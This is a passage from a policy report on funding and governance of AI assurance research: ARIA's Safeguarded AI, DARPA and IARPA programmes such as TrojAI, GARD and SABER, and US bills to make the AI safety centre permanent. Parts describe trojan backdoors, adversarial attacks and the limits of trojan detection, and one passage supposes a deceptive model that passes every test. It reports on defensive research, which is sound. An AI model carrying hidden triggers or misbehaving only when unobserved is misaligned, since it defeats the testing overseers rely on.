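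The Act does not guarantee ARIA any money. Under it, the minister "may" make grants to ARIA, attach conditions and require repayment. BEIS describes the usual conditions as rules for managing public money, but the Act does not limit the conditions to such rules.

| Point of political contact | What ministers can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Set ARIA's budget in a spending review | No minimum in the Act |
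| Purpose | Choose the chair; attach conditions to grants | ARIA chooses its own fields of research |
| Choice of projects | Give orders on national security grounds | No power to give orders on other grounds |
| Release of money | Pay yearly, with conditions | No duty to pay |

UKRI, the main funder of university research, gets more instructions than ARIA about what its money is for. Of UKRI's £38.6 billion for the four years to 2030, the science department (DSIT, 2026) assigns £14 billion to curiosity-driven research, £8 billion to government and social priorities, and £7 billion to innovative companies. ARIA receives one sum for all its research. UKRI's founding law gives it some protection by mentioning the Haldane principle, that experts should judge individual proposals. ARIA's Act omits the principle and instead protects its projects by giving ministers few powers to interfere.

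### ARIA's budget under Labour

The Conservatives promised £800 million for ARIA in 2020. Labour's June 2025 spending review promised it at least £1 billion for the four years to 2030, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025). The year-by-year plan that DSIT (2025) published in October gave ARIA £1.22 billion in total, with its budget rising from £184 million in 2025–26 to £220 million in 2026–27 and £400 million in 2029–30. The same plan cut UK AISI's funding from £66 million to £60 million a year, before the October 2026 increase.

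ARIA's funding increase can't be a result of the Act, which sets no amount. Labour ministers evidently liked the agency. In September 2025 they reappointed its chair, Matt Clifford, who had written the government's AI action plan. ARIA has therefore never had to rely on its legal protections against a government that wanted to close it.

ARIA's yearly budget figures could also change. DSIT calls them "a guide" and says it may take money from programmes that underspend or disappoint. ARIA is likely to underspend, because it stops projects that aren't working and doesn't try to use its whole budget. In 2025–26 it spent £152.3 million of the £183.9 million it was allowed, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025—26* (2026). Ministers decide what happens to the department's unspent money, so ARIA's underspending gives them a reason to reduce its budget.

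ARIA's long-term agreements make a sudden cut harder. In March 2026 it had active research agreements worth £514 million, more than twice its budget for the following year, although it had already paid part of that sum. A sharp budget cut might force ARIA to break some of these agreements, and ministers would have to answer for the unfinished projects. This protection would weaken if ARIA switched to shorter agreements.

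The government has also reorganised the departments overseeing ARIA. BEIS sponsored the agency first, then DSIT, and in July 2026 responsibility for research funding moved to the new business department. The Act gives powers over ARIA to "the Secretary of State" without naming a department, so ARIA could move between departments without a new law.

### How Safeguarded AI is meant to work

Companies usually check an AI system by testing it on many cases, which cannot rule out failures in untested cases. Safeguarded AI aims to prove mathematically that a system stays within set limits. Its first director, the software engineer David "davidad" Dalrymple, wanted guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

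Suppose an AI system controls an electricity grid. Engineers begin with a world model, a mathematical description of how demand, power stations and cables behave and how uncertain each is. They then write a specification of exactly what the AI may and may not cause. For example, it might allow the AI to raise the probability of a blackout by no more than one in a million, compared with doing nothing. A computer then searches for a proof certificate, mathematics showing that the AI meets the specification in the modelled grid.

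In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan for the programme, Ammann explains that a certificate can be very hard to find but easy to check. Engineers can therefore let an untrusted AI search for one, as long as a small, trusted program checks the result. The classic example of a certificate is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number, V, to every state of the grid. V is zero at the stable state and positive everywhere else. If V always falls while the grid is away from the stable state, the grid must move back towards it, as a marble in a bowl loses height until it rests at the bottom. The checker only has to confirm that V falls, without predicting every path the grid could take.

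The proof applies to the model, not to the grid. If the engineers forgot to model how cables sag in hot weather, the proof would still be valid, but the grid could fail. Ammann accepts that people have to audit the specifications and assumptions carefully, and the programme funds tools to help them. It also plans to monitor running systems so that operators notice when the real world stops matching the model. The approach suits a grid or a firewall better than a general chatbot, because nobody knows how to write a good mathematical model of everything users might do with a chatbot's advice.

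There is some evidence that proofs can protect real systems. Ammann cites a DARPA programme in which software with mathematical proofs of correctness, including software on a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. But the work of writing proofs grew quickly with the size of the system. Safeguarded AI is a bet that AI can do most of that work.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 teams in the theory part of the programme. Most are at British universities, including Oxford, Edinburgh and York, but the list also includes teams in Pisa and Tallinn, independent researchers and a non-profit that studies the theory of how AI systems learn. Another six teams, from fields such as law and economics, work on who should decide what risks are acceptable. A start-up called HASH is modelling the supply of medicines. ARIA's *Funded projects* marks at least seven of the theory projects as closed,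 which may only mean that they finished on schedule.

### How ARIA changed its own programme

Safeguarded AI began in 2024 with three technical areas. ARIA has since cancelled one, expanded another and redirected the third.

| Original area | Its task | What ARIA did |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Build the languages and software for models, specifications and proofs | Expanded it and renamed it Tooling |
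| Machine learning | Develop AI that helps write models and trains systems people can verify | Cancelled it and moved £18 million to Tooling |
| Applications | Try the method in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials | Dropped the second round and turned to cybersecurity |

The machine learning funding, a single £18 million grant, was nearly a third of the programme's money. ARIA (2025) had invited applications by 1 October 2025 and had already paid a few teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. As he recalls in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

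Dalrymple's reason was that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, so companies would soon develop most of the necessary abilities anyway. That is a reasonable argument against funding the same work twice. Ammann points to a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line piece of scientific software, which would take a human engineer an estimated two to 17 weeks. But the grant would have gone to a non-profit with strict requirements on governance and security, and without it the programme depends more on companies' models. Ammann acknowledges that the help those models can give still depends on their reliability and alignment.

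ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for uses in physical systems such as energy networks, although it let existing projects finish. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director in 2026, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser.

The programme's stated purpose has changed as well. An earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page said the programme would develop "the safety standards we need for transformational AI". Dalrymple had planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would limit the risks from other AI systems, and to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only with a gatekeeper in place. Ammann now thinks international agreement on this is unlikely in time. The programme instead aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that is hard to attack. That is useful AI assurance, but it does less to answer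 the original question of how people could safely use an AI system more capable than themselves.

There is no public evidence that ministers asked for any of these changes. The new focus on cybersecurity matches the government's, but ARIA's technical explanation is enough to account for it. Still, ARIA's insulation from ministers did not protect applicants from losing the chance of a grant. Three or four people at ARIA ended part of the programme in a few conversations, about as quickly as a minister could have.

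ARIA handled its cancellation better than the NSF handled its own in 2025, when the NSF used form letters to end awards already in progress. ARIA stopped a competition before choosing a winner, kept existing tooling contracts in place, and published an interview in which Dalrymple explained the decision.

The newer grants may give researchers less secure funding. In the cybersecurity competition that opened in September 2026, teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks what they build. ARIA says it may make no awards in a round and may pause or close the competition early. A small company can work in eight-week cycles, but they are too short to support a doctoral student.

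### The American awards

Dominic Cummings, an adviser to then prime minister Boris Johnson, proposed ARIA as an agency free of red tape, and the Conservative government exempted it from the Freedom of Information Act. Journalists and campaigners therefore cannot use that law to obtain, for example, ARIA's internal advice on why it chose one team over another.

In 2026 Amin and Wichers questioned some of those choices in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, a joint investigation by the Guardian and the campaigning news site Democracy for Sale. They reported that £52 million of the £400 million ARIA had allocated in two years went to 12 American technology companies and investors. Nine were based in the United States, and the other three had American headquarters and had set up British branches shortly before winning their awards. Normal Computing created its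 British company three weeks before its £6 million agreement began, and the investment firm Pillar VC created one a day before receiving £10.9 million. Rain Neuromorphics, which is backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, won almost £9 million to develop energy-efficient AI. Amin and Wichers could not establish whether Rain was still trading, and ARIA has closed one of the company's two contracts. They do not mention Safeguarded AI, and the awards they describe were mostly for computer hardware, brain devices and help for new companies.

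Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, said it was unclear how such awards served the aims in ARIA's Act. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to UK-based teams. It said it funds foreign organisations to bring their skills to Britain, and that its contracts with them protect British interests.

Both sides' figures can be right, because the £52 million is 13% of £400 million, less than the 20% left over from ARIA's 80%. ARIA's annual report puts the non-British share of its 2025–26 awards at 14.6%. It is less clear whether ARIA counts a three-week-old British branch of an American company as a UK team.

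The awards were probably lawful, because the Act lets ARIA fund work abroad and requires it only to "have regard to the desirability" of benefiting the UK. The companies also offer some evidence that the awards were good value. Normal Computing says it has put about one and a half times its award back into Britain. Fifty Years, an investment firm that received £7 million to teach scientists to start companies, had supported 86 people and 26 new companies by the time of ARIA's annual report. However, these figures come from ARIA and the firms it funds, and the scientists might have started some of the new companies without help.

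### Freedom from ministers and from scrutiny

ARIA is subject to some outside checks. The government's auditor examines its accounts every year, and ministers must present its annual report to Parliament. ARIA also publishes a list of its contracts and grants above £25,000, and Amin and Wichers relied on its public records to find the American awards. In 2025 Democracy for Sale won a legal ruling that ARIA must answer requests for environmental information, and by that November ARIA was replying to one about biodiversity (ARIA 2025).

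These checks show the public who received money, but much less about why. An exemption from freedom of information law can help a funder of risky research, because staff may assess unusual ideas more frankly if they don't expect their doubts to become public. It also saves a small agency the work of answering requests; ARIA had 86 staff in March 2026. But it makes a poor decision harder to distinguish from a bold one that failed. ARIA expects many of its projects to fail, so outsiders can't judge it by counting failures and need to see its reasoning.

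Secrecy can also weaken the independence it is supposed to protect. If voters came to believe that ARIA was giving public money to well-connected American investors, ministers could act before 2032 by replacing the chair, attaching a condition that limits foreign awards, or cutting the budget in the 2027 spending review. Safeguarded AI could then lose funding because of a dispute about computer chips or start-up courses. ARIA could reduce that risk by publishing its reasons for choosing each foreign team, which the Act does not require.

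## Defence and intelligence agencies as funders

Britain modelled ARIA on the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the US Defense Department created in 1958. DARPA and its counterpart for the intelligence services, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), have funded work on AI assurance under the last three administrations. DARPA's budget and most of the programmes suggest that this support is steady whoever governs, which would give some researchers a more stable source of funding than the NSF. The Pentagon's own testing and AI offices have faced more disruption since 2025.

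### DARPA's budget under three administrations

Adjusted for inflation, DARPA's budget was only 2.4% lower in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). The later figures in the table come from *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) by the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Each percentage compares an amount with the previous year's figure in the table.

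| Fiscal year | DARPA | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, last budget of Trump's first term | $3.50 billion | – |
| 2025, last budget Biden requested | $4.41 billion | $9.06 billion |
| 2026, enacted | $4.32 billion (−2%) | $8.75 billion (−3%) |
| 2027, requested | $5.04 billion (+17%) | $3.96 billion (−55%) |

The 2025 figure for DARPA includes $130 million on a separate line for small-business research, which does not appear in the later columns. DARPA's 2026 appropriation was 2% lower than the year before if that money is counted, and 1% higher if it is excluded.

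DARPA also received $467 million for 2026 from a separate law that Republicans passed by reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. One party alone approved almost a tenth of the agency's funding that year. Including the $467 million in the 2026 total reduces the increase requested for 2027 from 17% to 5%.

AI assurance has no budget line of its own, so the total shows little about how much DARPA spends on it. In 2025 DARPA had a $353 million line for information and communications technology. The 2026 budget replaced it with much broader headings, such as "Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics", which holds $1.3 billion. DARPA could halve its work on AI assurance without any visible change in these accounts.

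Funding for other military research is less secure than DARPA's. The 2027 request would cut the Pentagon's basic research by 9% and its applied research by 15%, compared with the regular 2026 appropriation. The Army has three budget lines for AI research, worth $68 million in 2026, which would get no money under the request. The Army may plan to continue the work under other headings, but a university group that depends on one of these lines can't be sure of that.

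### Five programmes

In 2019, during Trump's first term, DARPA launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). As an example of such deception, DARPA (2019) described an altered stop sign that a self-driving car mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Existing defences worked only against particular attacks, so GARD's researchers looked for defences that would work against whole categories of attack. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one team under a four-year, multimillion-dollar award. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the researchers released a virtual test platform, a software toolbox and a dataset that anyone can use. By March 2024, under Biden, DARPA had passed defences from the programme to the Pentagon's AI office, as reported in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

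IARPA invited proposals for its TrojAI programme in the same year. A "trojan" is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and can later set off with a trigger. IARPA's *TrojAI* describes a system that correctly distinguishes soldiers from civilians, except that it classifies anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. The system would pass ordinary tests because the patch is rare.

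Work on the programme began in 2020, and IARPA extended it in 2022, under Biden. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways to find a trojan, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular input. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers a model has learned, without running the model. It is fast but works poorly on large models. Trigger inversion searches backwards for an input that would set off the trojan. It needs far more computing power but was arguably the more successful method, especially as the models grew.

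Neither method solved the problem. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a trojan and be certain the model is clean. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models, because a trigger could be almost any text, or even an abstract idea. The teams also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses a model picks up by itself. For instance, a model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to look for grass. Some of the programme's methods can also help find and fix these flaws, so the research is useful even without an attacker.

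DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) programme is more theoretical, and its researchers are testing whether mathematics can guarantee what a generative AI system will and won't be able to do. According to DARPA's *AIQ*, a model may answer a test question correctly but fail when someone rewords it, so a test score alone guarantees little. DARPA announced the programme in May 2024, under Biden (DARPA, 2024). It signed a contract with the research institute SRI International on 15 May 2025, under Trump (SAM Daily, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, 2025). The software company Kitware announced a $3.7 million AIQ contract that December (Kitware, *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*, 2025), so the programme was almost certainly still running in 2026.

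A newer DARPA programme, SABER, will build a "red team" to attack military AI systems and find their weaknesses. Its manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, presented the plans to potential contractors on 12 March 2025 in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. Researchers have shown many attacks on AI in laboratories, but nobody knows how well they work on a battlefield. The team will test these attacks on self-driving ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years, according to DARPA's *SABER*. DARPA still lists the programme but has not published its total cost.

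IARPA's BENGAL programme (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations), which concerns flaws in language models, has changed the most. In December 2023, IARPA's *BENGAL* (2023) listed four topics and a planned start in 2024. The first topic was how to detect bias in language models and use the models to suggest diverse points of view. The current description, IARPA's *BENGAL*, gives a 2026 start and lists only three topics: false answers, leaks of sensitive information, and unreliable or poisoned sources. Five contractors are taking part, including IBM and Columbia University.

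IARPA has not explained the delay or the missing topic. The omission fits the administration's objections to research on bias, but IARPA may not have received a good enough proposal on the subject. MeriTalk reported that after IARPA had chosen the contractors, its director, Rick Muller, still spoke of studying how bias enters AI models.

GARD, TrojAI, AIQ and BENGAL all continued after a change of president, which is better evidence of stable support than the budget totals. But each programme ends after a few years, even if the agency's budget doesn't fall. TrojAI left its hardest problems unsolved, and BENGAL covers poisoned sources rather than hidden triggers. A researcher who wants to keep working on triggers has to find a new programme or another funder.

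### Why the support lasts

Presidents who want to cut spending often spare defence. The White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline* (2026) proposes to cut non-defence spending by $73 billion, or 10%, while raising defence spending. This distinction benefits researchers who test AI for the military, but may not help those who study the same weakness in hospital software. DARPA quotes Bastian making the military case for SABER, which is that soldiers "deserve to know the AI they're using is secure".

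Congress is also unusually generous to military research. Biden requested a 13% cut to the Pentagon's early-stage research for fiscal 2023, but Congress increased it by 18%, to $22.3 billion, according to Will Thomas of the American Institute of Physics. The year before, Congress had rejected another requested 13% cut and provided a 12% increase, he reports. For 2027, the Senate's draft defence bill includes $203 billion for all military research, development and testing. That is 40% more than the regular appropriation for 2026, but slightly less than the 2026 total including reconciliation money. MeriTalk reports that Republican appropriators in the Senate want to move more of the administration's request into regular appropriations bills to make funding "stable, sustainable, and predictable".

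A military programme can lose support when people see it as a threat to citizens. In 2003 DARPA was developing Total Information Awareness, a system to search a huge database for signs of terrorist plans. Congress restricted its funding after some members and the American Civil Liberties Union objected that it threatened Americans' privacy.

DARPA's staffing also helps, because turnover does not follow the election calendar. Its hundred or so programme managers usually serve for three to five years and about a quarter leave each year, so a new president does not face a sudden wave of vacancies. DARPA managers create their own programmes, while NSF managers, according to the Congressional Research Service, usually inherit existing ones. A DARPA manager can also skip peer review, and needs only the agreement of the office director and the agency's director to start or end a project.

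That freedom makes DARPA quick, but it gives researchers little protection. They work mainly under contracts, which the government can normally end for its own convenience, and they aren't guaranteed peer review. Their funding has been steadier than the NSF's because presidents and Congress wanted the research. If a president opposed the research, DARPA's rules would be less of an obstacle than the NSF's were in 2025.

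Even DARPA has had some upheaval since the last election, with a new director in May 2025 and a new deputy that August. It no longer lists the Information Innovation Office, where SABER began, among its technical offices. The new director, Stephen Winchell, previously ran AI work for another Pentagon office and worked with a start-up on AI security, so he probably considers the subject important.

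### Changes at the Pentagon's testing and AI offices

Research on AI assurance lasts longer if a government office needs the results. For GARD, that office was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the Pentagon set up to combine its AI and data work. In 2025 the office abolished its technology directorate, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal 2024, according to MeriTalk's *DoD CDAO to Cut CTO Directorate in FY2026 Budget*. An official said this would have "minimal mission impact" but did not explain what would happen to the directorate's projects.

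In August 2025 the Pentagon placed the AI office under its head of research and engineering. MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* reported that many of the office's senior leaders and technical staff had already left. The move could help assurance because DARPA reports to the same official, so its results could reach the office more easily. But DARPA's tools for defending AI systems would be of little use to the office if the people who understand them have left.

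Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named another new head of the office, Cameron Stanley, in a January 2026 speech. He also listed "test and evaluation" among the barriers to faster use of AI and said "we are blowing up these barriers", according to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A new team has the authority to waive any requirement not set by statute.

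Hegseth has a point if an outdated test delays a harmless program for months. But the Pentagon will judge its AI projects partly by how fast they deploy, which gives managers a reason to ask for a waiver when a test might go badly. Even if SABER develops an excellent method for attacking military AI, commanders may still be free to skip it.

The 2027 budget request would also cut the Pentagon's account for operational testing, which checks whether new equipment works under realistic conditions, from $336 million to $112 million. This two-thirds cut is deeper than the one Trump requested for the NSF. The account covers all kinds of weapons, so the size of the cut does not show how much AI testing would stop.

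On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, following Trump's order on terminology. This is probably the least important change. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that existing programmes and partnerships will continue. The Marine Corps has told its staff that the rules on responsible AI use stay the same under the new vocabulary, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

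IARPA is harder to assess from outside, because most of the US intelligence budget is secret. IARPA belongs to the office of the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, who also leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force. BENGAL's late start shows that an intelligence programme can be delayed by two years without any public cancellation.

### What defence money leaves out

If the NSF's budget shrank and defence became the main source of public money, some AI safety research would carry on much as before, because military-funded research is not always secret. GARD and TrojAI both released tools or data to the public, and NIST ran a public leaderboard where teams could compare their trojan detectors.

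Researchers are less likely to share their work openly as it gets closer to real weapons. GARD's researchers could publish an attack on a road-sign reader, but a report on how to fool a particular military drone would help an enemy. Outside scientists may therefore never be able to check SABER's most important findings. Security clearances generally go only to American citizens, which would exclude many computer science doctoral students from such work.

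Congress may further limit work with foreign partners. The Senate's defence authorization bill for 2027 would write the Pentagon's research security programme into law and extend an existing limit on funding for collaboration in fundamental research, according to Bill Sponsor's list of its sections. An American alignment group that works with colleagues abroad might have to choose between those partnerships and defence funding.

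Civilian harms would get attention mostly by accident. A method that stops a language model from inventing facts is as useful to a doctor as to an intelligence analyst, and AIQ is meant to serve society as well as the military. But nobody in this system is responsible for checking whether a hiring program treats women unfairly, and BENGAL, which came closest to that subject, no longer lists bias as a topic. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits SABER to "discriminative" AI, which classifies things instead of generating text or pictures. This excludes language models, the kind of AI that most people use.

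Long-term alignment research would probably lose the most. None of the five programmes is mainly about alignment. TrojAI comes closest, because a model that has learned to deceive people might behave like one with a trojan, passing every test and misbehaving only in particular circumstances. But TrojAI's organisers planted many of the triggers themselves, so they could check whether a detector was right. Researchers looking for deception that arises during ordinary training have no such way to check, and may need many years to develop one. A defence agency has good reason to pay for a detector it can use on next year's drones, but much less reason to fund a theory of alignment with no military customer.

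## Bills to write AI safety bodies into law

No statute establishes the US centre. The Commerce Department created it in 2023, and a commerce secretary could close it by the same kind of decision. Since 2024, members of Congress have introduced bills to write the centre into law, but none had passed by early December 2026.

Writing an AI safety body into law prevents a cabinet secretary from ending it by announcement, which is the quickest way to close one. Congress can still repeal the law, which normally takes 60 votes in the Senate, or stop funding the body, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment. The president can also leave the body in law but remove everyone in it. In April 2026, the White House fired every member of the National Science Board, which is established by statute.

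Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind most of these bills, argues for them on grounds of continuity. He told a hearing in January 2026 that it was unhealthy for every administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", MeriTalk reported. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that codifying the centre was important but wanted it to concentrate on technical standards. Obernolte puts more weight on testing models, so the two could support the same law and still disagree about the centre's purpose.

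### Four attempts since 2024

The first attempt was the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the advocacy group Center for AI Policy endorsed it. The committee approved the bill on 11 September 2024, but it went no further and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The bill aimed for American leadership in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The matching line in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), Obernolte's current bill, mentions only the "evaluation of artificial intelligence systems".

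That bill, H.R. 9363, is one of three from 2026. Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had already included a version of the centre in the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a package of more than 20 earlier proposals. On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft would also regulate AI companies and override some state laws.

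| | American Leadership in AI Act | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money authorized | $10 million for 2027 | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees |
| Head of the centre | NIST's director, or someone acting for the director | Appointed by the commerce secretary, through NIST's head | Appointed by the commerce secretary |
| Main tasks | Research on measuring reliability, security and safety | Tests of American and foreign models; research on security | Both of these, plus licensing auditors of AI companies |
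| Duty to publish test results | None | None; the director "may" publish | Only summaries of auditors' findings |
| Protection from interference | Rules on scientific integrity, with anonymous reporting | A place in White House discussions of AI policy | The same, plus fees it can spend without an appropriation |
| Expires after | Six years | Five years | Three years |
| December 2026 | Introduced in April | Approved in committee | Succeeded by the FRONTIER Act, still in committee |

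H.R. 9363 has advanced furthest. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 on 25 June, after adding work on AI agents, interpretability and AI systems that do AI research. The full House does not appear to have voted on it.

### How much money to name

Obernolte's bill authorizes $20 million a year, a fifth of what he thinks the centre needs. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that when he withdrew his amendment for $100 million, he expected to have a better idea of the right figure by the time the bill reached the House floor. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also wanted more than $20 million, but not so much that it would put the bill's progress at risk. FedScoop reported that Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said at the same session that she would have supported the amendment.

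The lower figure could hold the centre's funding below what the president wants, even though the bill is meant to protect the centre. Trump has requested $27 million or $28 million for it in 2027, and under congressional rules an authorized sum can limit a later appropriation. Congress often waives such rules, but the limit would still give opponents of the increase an argument they don't have today.

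The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text on which the committee voted, would also limit the centre to 15 technical experts hired outside the normal government pay scale, who could earn as much as the vice president. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew that as well. The June draft has no cap, which may matter as much as the larger sum, since the centre competes for staff with companies that pay far more.

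The draft authorizes $300 million for the centre over three years but does not appropriate the money. News coverage overstated this. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) said the draft would "appropriate" the money, and Cybersecurity Dive said it would give the centre a $300 million budget.

### What happened to the $81 billion

Congress can authorize much more money than it later provides. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $81 billion for the NSF over five years, an average of $16 billion a year. For 2026, Congress gave the agency $8.75 billion, a little over half that average. Widder points out that the semiconductor industry did better because the act itself appropriated money for it.

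Congress had previously authorized much more money for the NSF than it went on to appropriate. In 2002 it authorized the agency's budget to grow from $5.5 billion to $9.8 billion over five years, but it appropriated only $5.9 billion in the final year. Widder counts four unkept promises in twenty years to double the budget. Adjusted for inflation, the NSF's 2026 budget is almost exactly what it was in 2006.

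He argues that each of these laws gave the NSF new duties, which remained even when the money did not arrive, so the agency had less freedom to decide how to use the money it had. The US centre could end up in the same position. The Great American AI Act lists 27 duties for the centre's director, from testing models to keeping a list of occupations that need AI training. With its present budget of about $10 million, the centre would have to neglect many of them or take evaluators away from testing.

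A statute gives a unit some protection from a president who wants to close it. Trump's 2027 budget request would cut the NSF's technology directorate, which a statute created, by 43%. It would abolish the social science directorate, which has no statute behind it. The comparison is loose, because the administration was always likely to prefer new products to social science. Still, the president could only shrink the technology directorate, because abolishing it would require a change in the law.

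### Public computing

The National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers and students access to computing power, data and software that their universities could not buy. A president can end a pilot by letting it run out, without announcing a cut. The CREATE AI Act, H.R. 2385, would make the resource permanent. The House Science Committee held the bill for more than a year before approving it 29 to 0, on the same day as the bill for the centre. It too seems to be waiting for a floor vote.

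Obernolte's argument for it, according to Roll Call, is that advanced research needs more and more computing power, and that if only large companies can afford it, they will do the research "behind closed doors". The argument is particularly good when applied to safety research, because outsiders can't check a company's claims about a large model without a machine that can run it.

The American Leadership in AI Act and the Great American AI Act would also write the resource into law. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the second bill lists $100 million a year for the centre but no sum for the computing. Permanent legal status without funding would help a computing resource less than an office of evaluators, because chips become outdated within a few years. If Congress passed a statute without appropriating money, American universities would be little better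 off than British ones were after Labour shelved unfunded computing plans in 2024.

### Would the bills have prevented the events of 2026?

If Congress had fixed the centre's name in law, the second renaming, in September 2026, would probably not have happened, because Trump's "Super Intelligence" order binds agencies only as far as the law permits. H.R. 9363 would give the centre a fourth name, although the table of contents in the committee's text still uses the 2025 name.

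None of the bills would have kept Collin Burns in his job. They do not give the director a fixed term, limit the grounds for dismissal or require Senate confirmation. H.R. 9363 requires a qualified director, but nobody had questioned Burns's qualifications. Its three-month deadline for an appointment applies only to the first director, so the post could still have stood empty after July, as it did. The American Leadership in AI Act avoids a vacancy by putting NIST's director in charge, which is similar to the centre's current part-time arrangement. ARIA's chief executive is better protected, because ministers can remove the holder of that post only on security grounds.

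It is less clear whether the bills would have prevented the halt to publication. H.R. 9363 lets the centre's director decide which assessments to publish, so the national cyber director would have had a weaker basis for telling the centre to stop. But the commerce secretary can dismiss the centre's director at any time, which gives the director good reason to comply. A requirement to publish findings within a set time, with dangerous details removed, would have made withholding them illegal, but no bill includes one. The Great American AI Act requires regular reports, but only on what private auditors find across the industry, so outsiders would still not learn how a particular American model performed in the centre's own tests.

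The American Leadership in AI Act would hold the centre to the scientific integrity rules in a 2007 law, which are meant to prevent officials from suppressing or distorting government research. It would also let staff report breaches anonymously. Those rules might have helped someone inside the centre to object in June, but they would not have led to a report being released.

Both of the other bills would entitle the director to take part in any White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies. This right might have given the centre a place in Gold Eagle, the programme on software weaknesses, if the White House had accepted that the programme was AI policy. It would have helped the centre less in the dispute over Anthropic's models, which a few advisers and cabinet members settled among themselves.

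The Great American AI Act's strongest funding provision would let the centre charge auditors and large AI developers for its costs and spend the proceeds without waiting for Congress. A late budget or a stopgap could not affect that income. The draft also makes its appropriations available "until expended", so if Congress kept to those terms, a president could not withhold the money until it lapsed on 30 September. However, part of the centre's income would come from the companies it monitors, which would have a reason to lobby for low fees.

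### Objections to a permanent centre

A fixed mandate can go out of date because AI changes faster than Congress legislates. The Great American AI Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. If developers find a way to train with fewer operations, an equally dangerous model could fall below that threshold. H.R. 9363 handles this better by directing the centre to define the systems it covers and update that definition. However, this flexibility also gives a new administration more influence, because the centre would have to write the definition with the White House science office and the intelligence director. An administration that wanted fewer tests could press for a narrow definition.

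Expiry dates are the other way to deal with an ageing mandate, but they weaken the protection further, because an opponent of the centre would only have to block a renewal rather than pass a repeal. If the Great American AI Act passed this December, its provisions on the centre would lapse in December 2029, less than a year after the next president takes office and about when the centre would need them most.

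Some opponents fear that a permanent testing office will grow into a regulator. H.R. 9363 addresses this by giving the director no power to make or enforce rules, and by banning any government from using information that a company shares with the centre to regulate that company. The ban probably makes companies more willing to share. It also means that if a developer told the centre about a dangerous flaw and then did nothing, the authorities could not use that disclosure to regulate it.

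The fear is more reasonable for the larger bill, the Great American AI Act, under which the centre would license auditors, discipline them and refer cases to the attorney general. Those powers are already a form of regulation. The bill's successor, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Some people want such powers, but a centre that helps decide whether a product may be sold would have more enemies in industry than one that only measures, and a hostile administration would have more reason to control it.

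### The bargain over state laws

The Great American AI Act would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI, and their general laws would still apply. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, supporters argue that one national standard for developers would serve innovation better than a growing patchwork of state rules.

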